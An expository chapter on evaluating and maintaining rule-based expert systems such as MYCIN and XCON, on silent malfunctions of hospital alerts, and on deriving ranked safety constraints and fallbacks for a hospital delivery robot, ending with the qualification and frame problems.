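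MYCIN's score was the highest, but it was only 65% because the experts disagreed with each other. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a companion chapter to the trial, reports that two evaluators picked at random would agree on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. When an evaluator's own choice of treatment matched one of the prescriptions, the other evaluators' judgments of that prescription could be used to score the evaluator too. Scored this way, the evaluators averaged about 70%, and half of them scored above all ten prescribers. The MYCIN group had hoped that most experts would approve the program's advice in 90% of cases before any hospital used it, but concluded that this had probably been unrealistic.

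The trial is good evidence that MYCIN chose drugs for hard meningitis cases about as well as specialists did, but weak evidence that it chose better, because it beat the best-rated specialist by only two judgements out of 80. Yu and colleagues found that the prescribers' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, but the student's 30% rating could account for much of that difference.

Ten cases are even weaker evidence about rare failures. If MYCIN missed a treatable organism in one of every four such cases, it would still get through ten cases without a miss about 6% of the time. It would take about 300 cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than one in a hundred. The group had also run the program on several hundred other meningitis cases and reported that these confirmed its competence, but it had not used blinded evaluators for them.

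Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial left other questions open, including whether doctors would accept MYCIN and whether patients would do better with it. In the trial, MYCIN also worked from summaries that somebody else had prepared, whereas a tired doctor entering facts at night might leave out an important one.

When experts judge the program, it counts as right if it makes the same mistake they do. The group considered using patients' outcomes instead but decided against it, since patients sometimes die despite the best treatment and recover despite the wrong one. A robot is easier to check, because whether it hit the bed isn't a matter of opinion.

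### XCON's moving target

The trial tested MYCIN as it stood at the time, so its result becomes a less reliable guide to the program's performance with each later rule change. In some systems, rules change every day. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is about twelve every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

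Most of the changes were unavoidable, because the old rules went out of date whenever Digital Equipment introduced a new model or cable. No one person could keep track of all the products, so the company divided the rules into modules and let its maintainers specialise. It also developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite the system in it.

AT&T had a similar problem with telephone equipment and chose a language that makes checking easier. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues) describes AT&T's system, PROSE. Some of the products it configured changed almost as fast as Digital's. PROSE's language checks for contradictions automatically. Developers find many of them as soon as they compile a change, and others during testing.

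The trade-off was a language with no general way to say "or" or "not", partly so that the built-in reasoning would always be fast enough. The builders report no major problems from this and credit the checks with improving maintenance and results, but they give no measured comparison with ordinary rules. The restriction would be awkward for the robot because D3 depends on a "not" (no hazard is recorded), which its author would have to restate in positive terms.

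### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

A rule can also fail when nobody has changed it. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can damage the thyroid gland, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In February 2013, a researcher was demonstrating the alert when it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it.

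Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the cause to November 2009, when the internal code for amiodarone in the hospital's record system changed from 40 to 7099 but the rule still checked for 40. The fault lasted more than three years, until the hospital corrected it the day after the demonstration.

The failure was hard to see because it was gradual. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had to take the drug for a year before the alert was due, so no alerts were missing in the first year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as new patients replaced old ones. The alert appeared 23,519 times over the whole period, while a statistical model predicted about 33,293. The difference of 9,774 alerts represents a smaller number of patients, because the same patient can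 trigger the alert repeatedly.

The researchers then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. One alert, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, had stopped for 850 days. Somebody had added two conditions to it, apparently by accident, one about the child's sex and the other about smoking. Neither had a value to match, so both always failed. The researchers used a model to estimate that 176,708 alerts were missed. Staff were supposed to log every change, but their log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and an automatic log was also faulty. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

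Two other malfunctions produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. After a software upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. In the other case, a separate service that sorted drugs into classes restarted and then listed no drugs in its antiplatelet classes. Under the closed-world assumption, which also failed in the broken cable example, the alert rule treated every patient as not taking aspirin or a similar drug, so it advised doctors to prescribe such drugs to heart patients who were already taking them.

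People notice an alert that shouldn't be there much sooner than one that is missing. In a survey by the same researchers, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction at their organisations. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine from ongoing testing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey cannot show how common malfunctions are across American hospitals. It probably also undercounts silent malfunctions, because respondents could report only those that had been found.

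*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) gives a later and better count, based on five years of records for 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. Twenty-one alerts had suspicious patterns. Four proved to be malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One was a flu-vaccine reminder that staff switched off every spring and had twice forgotten to switch on again. At this rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have one or two malfunctions a year, or nearly four if all nine unexplained patterns were also malfunctions.

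The causes are much the same elsewhere. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found that changed codes, software upgrades and moves between computer systems caused alerts to malfunction in many organisations. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which the drug doesn't reach the whole body.

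An alert can go wrong even when its rules, codes and software are unchanged. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to dismiss it far more often. Engineers found no error in its logic and no change to the system. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time, and the alert no longer suited the way people worked.

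### Old cases and firing counts

MYCIN's builders knew that a new rule could spoil the program's advice on cases it used to get right. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and running all of them after each change, which programmers call *regression testing*. EMYCIN could do part of this by storing the correct result for a case, comparing it with the new result and explaining how the program had reached a wrong conclusion.

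Testers should run every case, including those that seem unrelated to the change. Whoever broke the lead alert probably meant to edit another rule, and would have tested only that one. Wright and colleagues recommended in 2016 that someone other than the rule's author should test it in the live system.

However, old cases can miss faults caused by a change of code, as the amiodarone alert shows. A stored case from 2008 would contain the code 40, so the rule would have passed the test. The demonstration exposed the fault because it used patients whose records had the new code. A hospital therefore needs some test patients whom staff enter afresh through the screens doctors use.

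The table shows which checks would probably have caught four of these failures.

| Check | Amiodarone code | Lead alert | Drug-class service | Isolation alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare codes in the rules with the current code list | yes | no | no | no |
| Rerun stored cases after every rule change | no | yes | no | no |
| Enter fresh test patients every week | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Count how often each alert fires or staff dismiss it | yes, slowly | yes | yes | yes |

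Counting covers the most failures because it needs no theory of what might go wrong. The usual tool is a *control chart*, which plots the count for each day or week and marks the range that chance alone would produce. If a rule fires on average m times in a period, the limits are

m ± 3√m

The amiodarone alert should have fired about 28 times a day, which puts the lower limit at 12. During the malfunction it averaged about 20 a day, so a daily chart might not have raised an alarm. On a weekly chart, the expected count is 196 and the lower limit is 154. The actual weekly average was about 138, so this chart would have shown the fault, probably in its second year. The limits would need some adjustment, because one patient can trigger many alerts and real counts therefore vary more than the formula allows.

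Charts also raise false alarms. Kassakian and colleagues used these limits together with tests for long runs and steady trends. The method flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious alerts it could be applied to, but it also flagged 44 that an expert had considered normal. It could not be used for about a third of the hospital's alerts because their counts had never been steady enough.

For the delivery robot, the routine would start with the checks that take the least effort. Whenever an engineer changes a rule or a sensor, a program compares every word in the rules with the words the sensors can send, then redraws the decision tables for the affected rules. The next step is to run the stored cases. These should include an obstacle at 0.99 m and another at 1.01 m, readings that arrive in either order, a lost reading, and every fault the robot has had. Some cases have to be run with the real robot in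 a real corridor, because a simulation that only checks whether D2 gives the order to stop will pass a robot that has become too fast for its 1 m limit.

Once the robot is back at work, staff can use its record of fired rules to count how often each rule fires. If D1 usually fires 100 times a day and drops to 40, somebody should check the sensor, even if nobody has complained, though the drop may only mean that the hospital has moved the beds out of the corridor.

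Firing counts can't show whether a rule works if it should fire only twice a year, because its count is usually zero anyway. An engineer has to create the situation on purpose, for example by unplugging the distance sensor during a trip and seeing whether the robot stops.

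## Writing safety rules for a system that acts

If an engineer unplugs the distance sensor and the robot stops, it passes the test, even if it has stopped in the doorway of a fire exit. Neither a rule checker nor a library of old cases would reveal a fault, because the robot has followed D2 exactly.

Advice can go wrong in the same way. John Fox, a cognitive scientist who built medical expert systems at a British cancer charity, worked on this problem for decades. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, point out that a well-made program working as intended can still give bad advice, for instance when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions. Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994), in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, mention the danger of giving gentamicin to a patient who has just had the cancer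 drug cisplatin, because both drugs can damage the kidneys. A program that knows only about infections could recommend gentamicin to such a patient after correctly concluding that it will cover every likely organism. Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, argues that sound inference is only part of a decision. The system also has to consider the harm each action could do, how much it needs to know before it can choose safely, and what to do if new information casts doubt on the choice.

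The author of safety rules therefore starts from the harms and works back to the actions:

1. List the harms to prevent.
2. For each action, trace how doing it, or failing to do it, could cause one of them.
3. Write a constraint against each of these.
4. Rank the constraints, for cases where the system cannot satisfy all of them.
5. Choose fallback actions for when no ordinary rule applies or something has failed.
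6. Record what all this assumes about the surroundings.

### From harms to constraints

The delivery robot could injure someone, block people's way in an emergency, deliver a medicine too late, or leave medicines where a visitor can take them. Engineers often do the second step with a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP. People who know the work go through the intended actions together, one by one, and ask what would happen if each came too early, too late, in reverse or not at all. Fox and Thomson recommend a short version at the start of every medical project. For the robot, such a study might produce this table.

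| Action | If it happens at the wrong moment | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (D2) | robot blocks a fire exit, or a bed on its way to surgery | robot hits somebody |
| Drive (D3) | robot hits somebody, or pulls away while a nurse has a hand in its drawer | medicine arrives late |
| Go to the charger (D4) | robot turns back with an urgent drug on board | battery runs flat, perhaps in a doorway |
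| Reverse (D5) | robot hits a person behind it | robot stays stuck behind a parked bed |

Every box contains a harm, so the robot has no action that is safe everywhere, and standing still is no exception.

The table also shows an ordinary mistake. D5 is supposed to back the robot away from a parked bed, but the bed is recorded as a hazard, and D2 stops the robot whenever a hazard is recorded. Each new reading of the bed lets D2 fire again and cancel the reversal. To fix this, the robot has to record which side a hazard is on.

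Some hazards are easier to remove than to write rules about. If the charger stands next to a fire exit, the hospital can move it. *Safety III* (2026) makes a similar point about aviation, where many of the most effective safety improvements changed the organisation of air transport and not just its equipment.

### Why "do no harm" is not enough

Giving the robot a single instruction never to harm anyone would be much shorter. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made this the First Law of Robotics in a 1942 story. His law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm by doing nothing, and it takes priority over human orders. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) ask what a program would need to follow it. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as ordered, but then leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a program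 brings disk use below 90% as ordered, but does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

An inference engine can't apply "do no harm" because no fact in working memory is labelled "harm". Weld and Etzioni consider several ways to define it. The designer could score every possible state of the world, but the program would then have to find the best plan instead of an acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Proving that each action is harmless would also take too long. The designer could engineer the program's reactions by hand, which might work for one task, but would have to do it again for every other task and for every user with a different idea of harm.

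They settle for two narrow kinds of constraint. A person names a condition C, and the program protects it in one of these ways:

- `dont-disturb(C)`: if C is true when the program receives its order, no step of the plan may make it false.
- `restore(C)`: if C is true when the program receives its order, it must be true again when the plan is finished, unless the order itself requires it to be false.

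A user might apply `dont-disturb` to the condition that every file is either still on the disk or copied to tape. `restore` suits the condition that a file is compressed, because the program may have to unpack the file to search it and can compress it again afterwards. A `dont-disturb` constraint takes priority over the user's order, so a program that can free disk space only by destroying the last copy of a file should refuse. The order takes priority over a `restore` constraint.

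Both compare the world with how it was at the start, so the program doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. This also means that `dont-disturb` constraints can never contradict each other, because a plan with no actions changes nothing and therefore satisfies any set of them.

Weld and Etzioni built the constraints into a *planner*, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint. Suppose it is thinking of deleting `paper.tex`, which nobody has copied to tape. The deletion would break the constraint, and the planner has four possible responses:

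- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true at the start (the file was already gone), there is nothing to protect, and the planner can add the action.
- *Confront*: if the action does harm only under some condition, make sure that condition is false when the action takes place.
- *Evade*: satisfy the constraint in another way, here by copying the file to tape.
- *Refuse*: leave the action out and look for another.

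The first response fails because the file exists, and the second fails because deleting a file always removes it. The planner must therefore copy the file or leave it alone. The comparison is fast, since its time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

The planner first finds a safe plan that reaches the goal, then adds clean-up steps to satisfy the `restore` constraints. By then it may have chosen an action that leaves a mess nothing can undo, even when a reversible action would also have reached the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not meet this problem in the cases they investigated because, they explain, most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible.

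The hospital wants to limit how long the robot stands in the fire exit, but neither kind of constraint can express a time limit. Under `dont-disturb(exit clear)`, the robot could never use the door, because it blocks the doorway for two or three seconds each time it passes through. Under `restore(exit clear)`, it could wait in the doorway for an hour, provided it left before the end of its round.

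Weld and Etzioni present the paper as a call to arms and leave much of the problem open. Their planner assumes that it has complete information and that nothing changes unless it acts. Neither is true in a corridor, where even a plan with no actions can cause harm. A robot standing in a doorway becomes dangerous without moving if a fire breaks out. They are also wary of the part of Asimov's law about inaction. A program required to prevent harm by others might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for danger, and they expect users would find it extremely annoying.

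They also don't settle who should list the conditions to protect. The planner saves the file only because somebody had already thought to protect files without a backup. In a hospital, the fire officer knows which doors must stay clear and the porters know which way the beds go to surgery, so no single person could write the whole list. The planner makes the list easy to obey, but people still have to do the HAZOP to produce it.

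### Ranking the constraints and rewriting the rules

Weld and Etzioni rank their constraints strictly, so no amount of convenience can outweigh a `dont-disturb` constraint. A strict ranking is easy to test, and it ensures that avoiding even a hundred late deliveries never justifies hitting someone. But the top constraints have to be conditions the robot can measure. If the top one were "never risk an injury", the robot would never move, because every trip carries some risk.

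A reasonable ranking for the robot, from the top, would be:

1. Don't move with the drawer open, or towards a space that the robot has not measured as clear.
2. Don't stand for more than 5 seconds in a marked zone, such as a fire exit or the way to surgery.
3. Deliver urgent medicines.
4. Keep enough charge to reach the charger.
5. Deliver everything else.

Giving the rules different salience values wouldn't enforce this ranking, because salience only determines which rule fires first. If D4 sent the robot to the charger, D3 could fire in the next cycle and send it back to the ward. The rules' conditions must be mutually exclusive, or every movement must pass a final check that no rule can bypass. The revised rules use both methods, with D2 as the final check.

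| Rule | Revised version | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If an obstacle is nearer than 1 m, record a hazard on that side (ahead or behind). | a second distance sensor |
| D2 | Stop or refuse any movement if the drawer is open, if there is a hazard on the side the robot is moving towards, or if no measurement from the last 0.3 seconds shows 1 m clear on that side. | a faulty drawer switch strands the robot |
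| D3 | If a delivery is pending, and the battery is at 10% or more or the delivery is urgent, drive. Enter a marked zone only if there is room to leave it on the far side. | longer waits at doors |
| D4 | If the battery is below 10% and no urgent delivery is pending, go to the charger. | the robot may run flat after an urgent trip |
| D5 | If stopped outside a marked zone for over 60 seconds during a trip, reverse at no more than 0.3 m per second and try another route. | slower escapes from blocked corridors |
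| D6 (new) | If stopped in a marked zone for over 5 seconds, leave by any side D2 allows. If there is none, call a porter and release the brakes. | anybody can push the robot away |

D2 now requires a fresh measurement, a condition that D3, D4 and D5 each needed after the sensor cable broke. An engineer who writes a seventh rule doesn't have to remember to add the condition, because D2 applies it to every movement. But any mistake in D2 now affects every movement too.

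The change to D3 resembles the rule at a box junction, where drivers may not enter until their exit is clear. If a marked zone is 2 m long and the robot is 1 m long, the robot must travel 3 m to clear the zone. With the usual 1 m to spare, it needs 4 m of open corridor, where it used to need 1 m. At visiting time it may have to wait several minutes, but it waits outside the doorway, and usually the only harm is a late delivery.

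D4 no longer turns the robot back when it is carrying an urgent drug. Suppose the longest delivery uses 4% of the battery and the trip from that ward to the charger uses 3%. A robot that starts at 9% delivers the drug and reaches the charger with 2% left. One that starts at 6% delivers the drug but has too little charge to return, so a porter has to push it. A hospital would probably accept that for an urgent drug. Deciding which drugs are urgent is harder. Once nurses notice that urgent requests arrive sooner, they are likely to mark more of them urgent, so the pharmacy should make the final decision.

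The old D5 applied only when a delivery was pending, so a robot blocked by a bed on its way to the charger would have stayed there until its battery ran out. The new version covers every trip, and D2 checks the space behind the robot before it moves. Backing 6 m out of a side corridor takes 20 seconds at 0.3 m per second, compared with 5 seconds at full speed. The robot stays where it is if there is a bed in front of it and somebody behind it.

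### Fallback actions

The most troubling cost comes from ranking the first constraint above the second. During an evacuation, people may be within a metre of the robot on every side. If it is in a doorway at that moment, D2 won't let it move, and it will block the exit for as long as people are trying to use it. Reversing the ranking would let the robot push into a crowd. Neither order is acceptable, which is why D6 ends with a fallback action that leaves the movement to people. They can see where to push the robot, and it is much easier to push with its brakes off. (The drawer has to lock, or the same fallback makes it easy to steal the medicines.)

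A fallback action is useless if it needs the part that has failed. When the robot's computer crashes, no rule can fire, including D6. Designers often use brakes that a spring holds shut and electric power holds open, so that the machine stops when the power fails. Such brakes would also lock this robot in place if its battery ran flat in a doorway, so it needs a mechanical release lever with a label that a stranger can find quickly.

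The right fallback also depends on where the robot is.

| What has failed | In an open corridor | In a marked zone |
|---|---|---|
| Front sensor | stop and call a porter | reverse out if the rear sensor shows 1 m clear, then stop and call a porter |
| Both sensors | stop and call a porter | stop, release the brakes and call a porter |
| Computer or power | spring brakes stop the robot | spring brakes stop the robot, and people use the lever |

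For projects that could not avoid AI, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, 2000) advised engineers to protect the AI part, such as an expert system, with ordinary components chosen through a hazard analysis. It advised them to withdraw from the project if they could not do this. For the robot, one protective component would be a bumper switch that cuts the motor current directly. The switch works even if all six rules are wrong, but only once the robot has touched something.

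Fox and Thomson suggest building something similar into the software. Their "guardian" functions monitor how people use an advisory program, flag unusual events and intervene if a decision looks wrong or nobody has dealt with a danger. These functions protect patients against some mistakes in the main rules, as long as they don't rely on the same faulty facts.

Fox argued in 1990 that a skilled supervisor should be able to override a system wherever this is practical. On the robot, the override could be a large red button that stops it. A nurse could press it when the robot is beside a patient who has fallen, but a visitor could also press it without good reason. Stopping the robot needlessly is a nuisance, but letting anyone switch off D2 would be dangerous, so the override for D2 should need a key.

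Stopping can't serve as a fallback when people depend on the action itself. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that a system people rely on to prevent harm needs spare capacity as well as a fail-safe mechanism. If a ward relies on the robot for a drug to treat cardiac arrest, no version of D6 will help a patient whose drug is stuck in the lift, so the ward needs its own stock in a cupboard.

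### Writing down the assumptions

All these constraints depend on facts about the hospital. The 1 m limit depends on the robot's speed and stopping distance, so it also depends on the floor being dry. D6 assumes that somebody keeps the map of marked zones up to date, a porter answers the call, and none of the zones is on a ramp, where a robot without brakes would roll away. Each assumption should be assigned to a named person who will notice when it stops being true, such as the engineer who sets the speed limit.

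Harper uses an aircraft accident to show how much can depend on such assumptions. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in severe weather and ran off the end of the runway. Its brakes had not come on at once because its weight was not resting evenly on the wheels. Braking in that state can send an aircraft off the side of the runway, so braking immediately also carried a risk. In Harper's opinion, the braking logic was right, and the main cause was that air traffic control had given the pilots the wrong wind. If so, checking the logic would not have found the fault. This is one engineer's reading, based partly on his memory of press reports, but it is still true that a system can choose a reasonable action and fail because conditions have gone beyond what its designers allowed for.

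Fox and Thomson propose keeping such information in a *safety case*, a document that lists the hazards the HAZOP found. The designers are obliged to address each hazard, and the document describes how they did so and why they think that was enough. A safety case for the robot would include the reason for the 1 m limit in D1 and D2.

### General safety rules or a fresh analysis

A full hazard analysis takes time, and many of the same dangers recur from one system to the next. In the early 1990s, Fox set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) to find a general design for programs that people could trust with dangerous decisions. As part of it, Hammond and colleagues studied many written plans for cancer trials and talked to clinical and pharmacy staff. They then wrote safety rules that don't mention any particular drug. One of them, slightly reworded, is:

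The system should avoid action 1 during action 2 if
1. the plan requires action 2,
2. action 2 has an effect that could be dangerous,
3. action 1 makes that effect worse or more likely, and
4. there is an alternative to action 1 that does not make the effect worse or more likely.

If action 2 is giving cisplatin and action 1 is giving gentamicin, the rule calls for a different antibiotic. Another rule covers treatments that weaken each other. For example, aspirin makes one form of the drug interferon less effective, but the painkiller indomethacin does not. A third rule adds a protective treatment, such as giving fluids before chemotherapy that is likely to cause vomiting. Hammond and colleagues were building these rules into OaSiS, a program that recommends cancer treatment and lets the doctor change its plan. The program would use two of the rules to check the doctor's changes.

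They suggest that rules in this form could work in other fields, and this one applies to the robot. Action 1 is mopping the corridor, and action 2 is the robot's round, which could end in a collision. A wet floor makes a collision more likely, and the cleaners can mop after the last round, so under the rule they should wait until then.

The main argument for general rules is that they can catch combinations nobody has examined. If a pharmacist records that a new drug harms the kidneys, the rule will warn against giving it with cisplatin, even if no analyst has considered the two together. A project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, planned to use such "safety axioms" against hazards that designers can't foresee. But the rule covers only combinations of recorded effects, so it would not have recommended mopping at night unless somebody had first recorded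 that robots skid on wet floors.

The facts can also differ sharply between cases that look alike. Hammond and colleagues mention one medicine that staff must shake well and another that they must not shake. No general rule about handling medicines could replace that knowledge. The fourth condition leaves another gap, because if gentamicin is the only antibiotic that will work, there is no alternative and the rule doesn't apply. The doctor still has to weigh the danger of the infection against the risk of damaging the kidneys.

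Even a good general rule can fail when engineers connect it to a sensor. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a blog post about rescue robots, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people, when in fact it avoided sources of heat. The robot would presumably also avoid a radiator, and it might not detect somebody in a thick coat. An analysis of that robot would have started with what its sensor detects.

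By 2003 Fox himself was arguing for an analysis of each system. He and Thomson argue that no single approach suits every application, because requiring a strict process for all of them would discourage people from building useful programs. They propose sorting applications into four levels according to what the HAZOP finds. At the most serious level, following the program's advice could cause significant, avoidable harm, as when it recommends a drug that is unsafe for the patient. At the least serious level, even misusing the program would have no identifiable effect on anybody's health. They would ask for the full safety process, with a detailed HAZOP and tests that cover every obligation, at every level except the least serious.

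Combining general rules with fresh analysis is easier than choosing between them. *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), a fuller account of the cancer work, recommends using both formal rules and informal analysis, and basing them on a detailed study of the field. The robot's designers could sensibly do the HAZOP first, then go through general rules like the one about cisplatin to see what the group has missed.

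There is little evidence that either method prevents harm. In 1994 OaSiS was only about to start its first trial in a clinic, and Hammond and colleagues give no figures on accidents or near misses. They also found that their first version, in ordinary logic, could not express the order of treatments or the difference between what a doctor must do and may do. Both matter in cancer care. For example, giving the drug taxol after cisplatin instead of before it can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells. They were trying out a richer logic meant to express both.

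In *John Fox on AI safety*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fox says that commercial developers had largely ignored his proposals for active safety management. He thinks they were too busy winning and keeping customers, and he expects that regulators will have to step in, as they did with drug companies. He says hospital robots do so few things that standard methods such as HAZOP are probably enough to make them safe in most conceivable circumstances. He sees no convincing reason to think this is true of more general systems, which will face dangers their designers often can't anticipate.

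## Whether initial rules can cover every situation

Fox's confidence in hospital robots depends on how much their designers can foresee. Adding a rule to stop when no other rule applies would give the delivery robot a response to every situation. But stopping in a fire exit is a bad response, so the question is whether rules written in advance can supply a suitable response in every situation. Several researchers have argued that they can't, and each of their arguments has a reply.

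### MYCIN and the cholera patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the best-known case against MYCIN in a 1984 lecture. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) reports that if a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were over because cholera drains the body of fluid.

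MYCIN's rules match drugs to organisms, and this drug suits this organism, so no rule has misfired. But the program has no way to represent illness or death, so none of its rules can be about keeping the patient alive while the drug works. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of McCarthy's lecture, adds that MYCIN doesn't predict a treatment's effects, so a doctor can't ask it what might go wrong if the patient takes penicillin.

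The test is a little unfair, since the Stanford group built MYCIN for meningitis and blood infections. A doctor would also know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for advice on it. McCarthy accepts that the program does reasonably well if the user has common sense and understands the program's limits. According to *Common Sense Reasoning*, which includes the questions after the lecture, he thought it unclear whether MYCIN needed common sense of its own.

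The obvious repair is to add a rule that recommends fluids for cholera. A more general rule would make the program reject any case outside the infections it was built for. MYCIN already rejected organisms it didn't recognize. If a doctor entered the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after the program was finished, it displayed "unrecognized response". It had no similar check for a recognized organism in a case it wasn't built to handle.

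Either repair would deal with cholera, but somebody had to notice the problem first. McCarthy calls systems like MYCIN "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't detect their own limits. When he asked specialists whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors, some said yes, provided that someone kept it up to date. Others said it was far from ready because it couldn't detect its limits. McCarthy suspected that they disagreed partly about whether doctors could be trusted to understand the documentation.

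He also doubted that if-then rules could represent ordinary knowledge at all. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a bang or a silence, and to predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on gravel. A production rule contains the fact only as part of one procedure, so the robot's designer would need one rule to report a collision after a loud bang and another to slow the robot down near sleeping patients. For a robot with a narrow job, though, the list of useful rules may be short enough to write.

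### The qualification problem

An action usually depends on more conditions than anyone can list, which McCarthy named the *qualification problem*. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) uses the example of starting a car. A potato in the tail pipe would prevent the car from starting, but sensible drivers don't check for one, because a driver who tried to verify every such condition would never leave. Even a driver who checked couldn't be certain, since somebody could put a potato there while the driver was walking round to the door.

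McCarthy's example in *Missionaries and Cannibals* (1980) is a puzzle in which six people have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone suggests walking to a bridge and, when told there isn't one, proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or have no oars, or meet a sea monster. The person who set the puzzle can rule out each of these possibilities, but not every possibility in advance.

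The robot's revised rules have the same weakness. They allow it to drive if the drawer is shut and a fresh measurement shows a clear path, even if a patient's drip line is caught on one corner or a child is sitting on top.

Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, from the same 1980 paper as the river puzzle, explains that a proof from a set of facts remains valid when more facts are added. People, however, revise their conclusions. Someone who knows a friend has a car may plan to ask for a lift, drop the plan on hearing the car is being repaired, and take it up again on hearing it will be ready in half an hour.

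*Default logics* allow a program to withdraw a conclusion in the same way. A default rule holds unless there is evidence of an exception, and the exceptions go in separate rules:

can_drive(R) ← delivery(R) and not abnormal(R)

abnormal(R) ← drawer_open(R)

abnormal(R) ← line_caught(R)

The first line means that robot R can drive if it has a delivery and nothing abnormal is known about it. An engineer who thinks of another exception adds a line without changing the others. Lawyers are used to this arrangement. In Antoniou's example from German law, the authorities usually expel a foreigner who has committed a crime, but a separate rule exempts political refugees.

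McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts require it to be. Thielscher shows that simply minimizing exceptions can give a wrong answer. If somebody puts a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the car, a program that looks for the explanation with the fewest exceptions finds two such explanations.

| | Putting the potato in | Starting the engine | Exceptions |
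|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible explanation | succeeds | fails because the pipe is blocked | 1 |
| Unwanted explanation | fails for no known reason | succeeds | 1 |

Each contains one exception, so counting exceptions can't separate them. Thielscher's repair takes causes into account. The program assumes at the start that nothing is abnormal, and changes this only if an action causes an abnormality. The potato blocks the pipe, which explains the engine's failure, but nothing causes the first action to fail. His method also allows for what he calls "miraculous" failures, where the engine won't start and none of the listed causes explains it.

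Defaults can also contradict each other. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, but Richard Nixon was both. Unless somebody ranks the two defaults, the logic supports either conclusion.

Default logics therefore give designers a good way to write down exceptions and a sensible conclusion to draw until one turns up, but they don't supply the exceptions. If nobody has thought of drip lines, the robot has no `line_caught` rule and will drive even when one is caught. McCarthy recognised this limit. He wrote that someone solving a puzzle may take it as settled that there is no bridge, but someone standing by a real river should treat this as a guess. The designer can require evidence instead of a guess for the most serious dangers, as D2 does for a clear path, but a robot that needed evidence on every condition would never leave the pharmacy.

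### What an action leaves unchanged

The *frame problem* concerns the effects an action doesn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two statements, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. It follows that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither statement rules out that moving it changed its colour.

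The designer could add a statement for every fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 200 facts, this would take nearly 4,000 statements, almost all of them too obvious to be worth writing. The better solution is a general default that a fact stays the same unless something changes it. Making this work in logic took years, partly because of difficulties like the one with the potato. According to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

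Rule engines had avoided this problem from the beginning, because a rule that fires changes only the facts named in its action. But this means a fact can stay the same when it should have changed. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and records the cup's new position. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The delivery robot could make the same mistake when it drives from the pharmacy to a ward with insulin in its drawer. A rule updates the robot's location, but the insulin remains listed in the pharmacy unless somebody has written a rule to update the insulin's location too.

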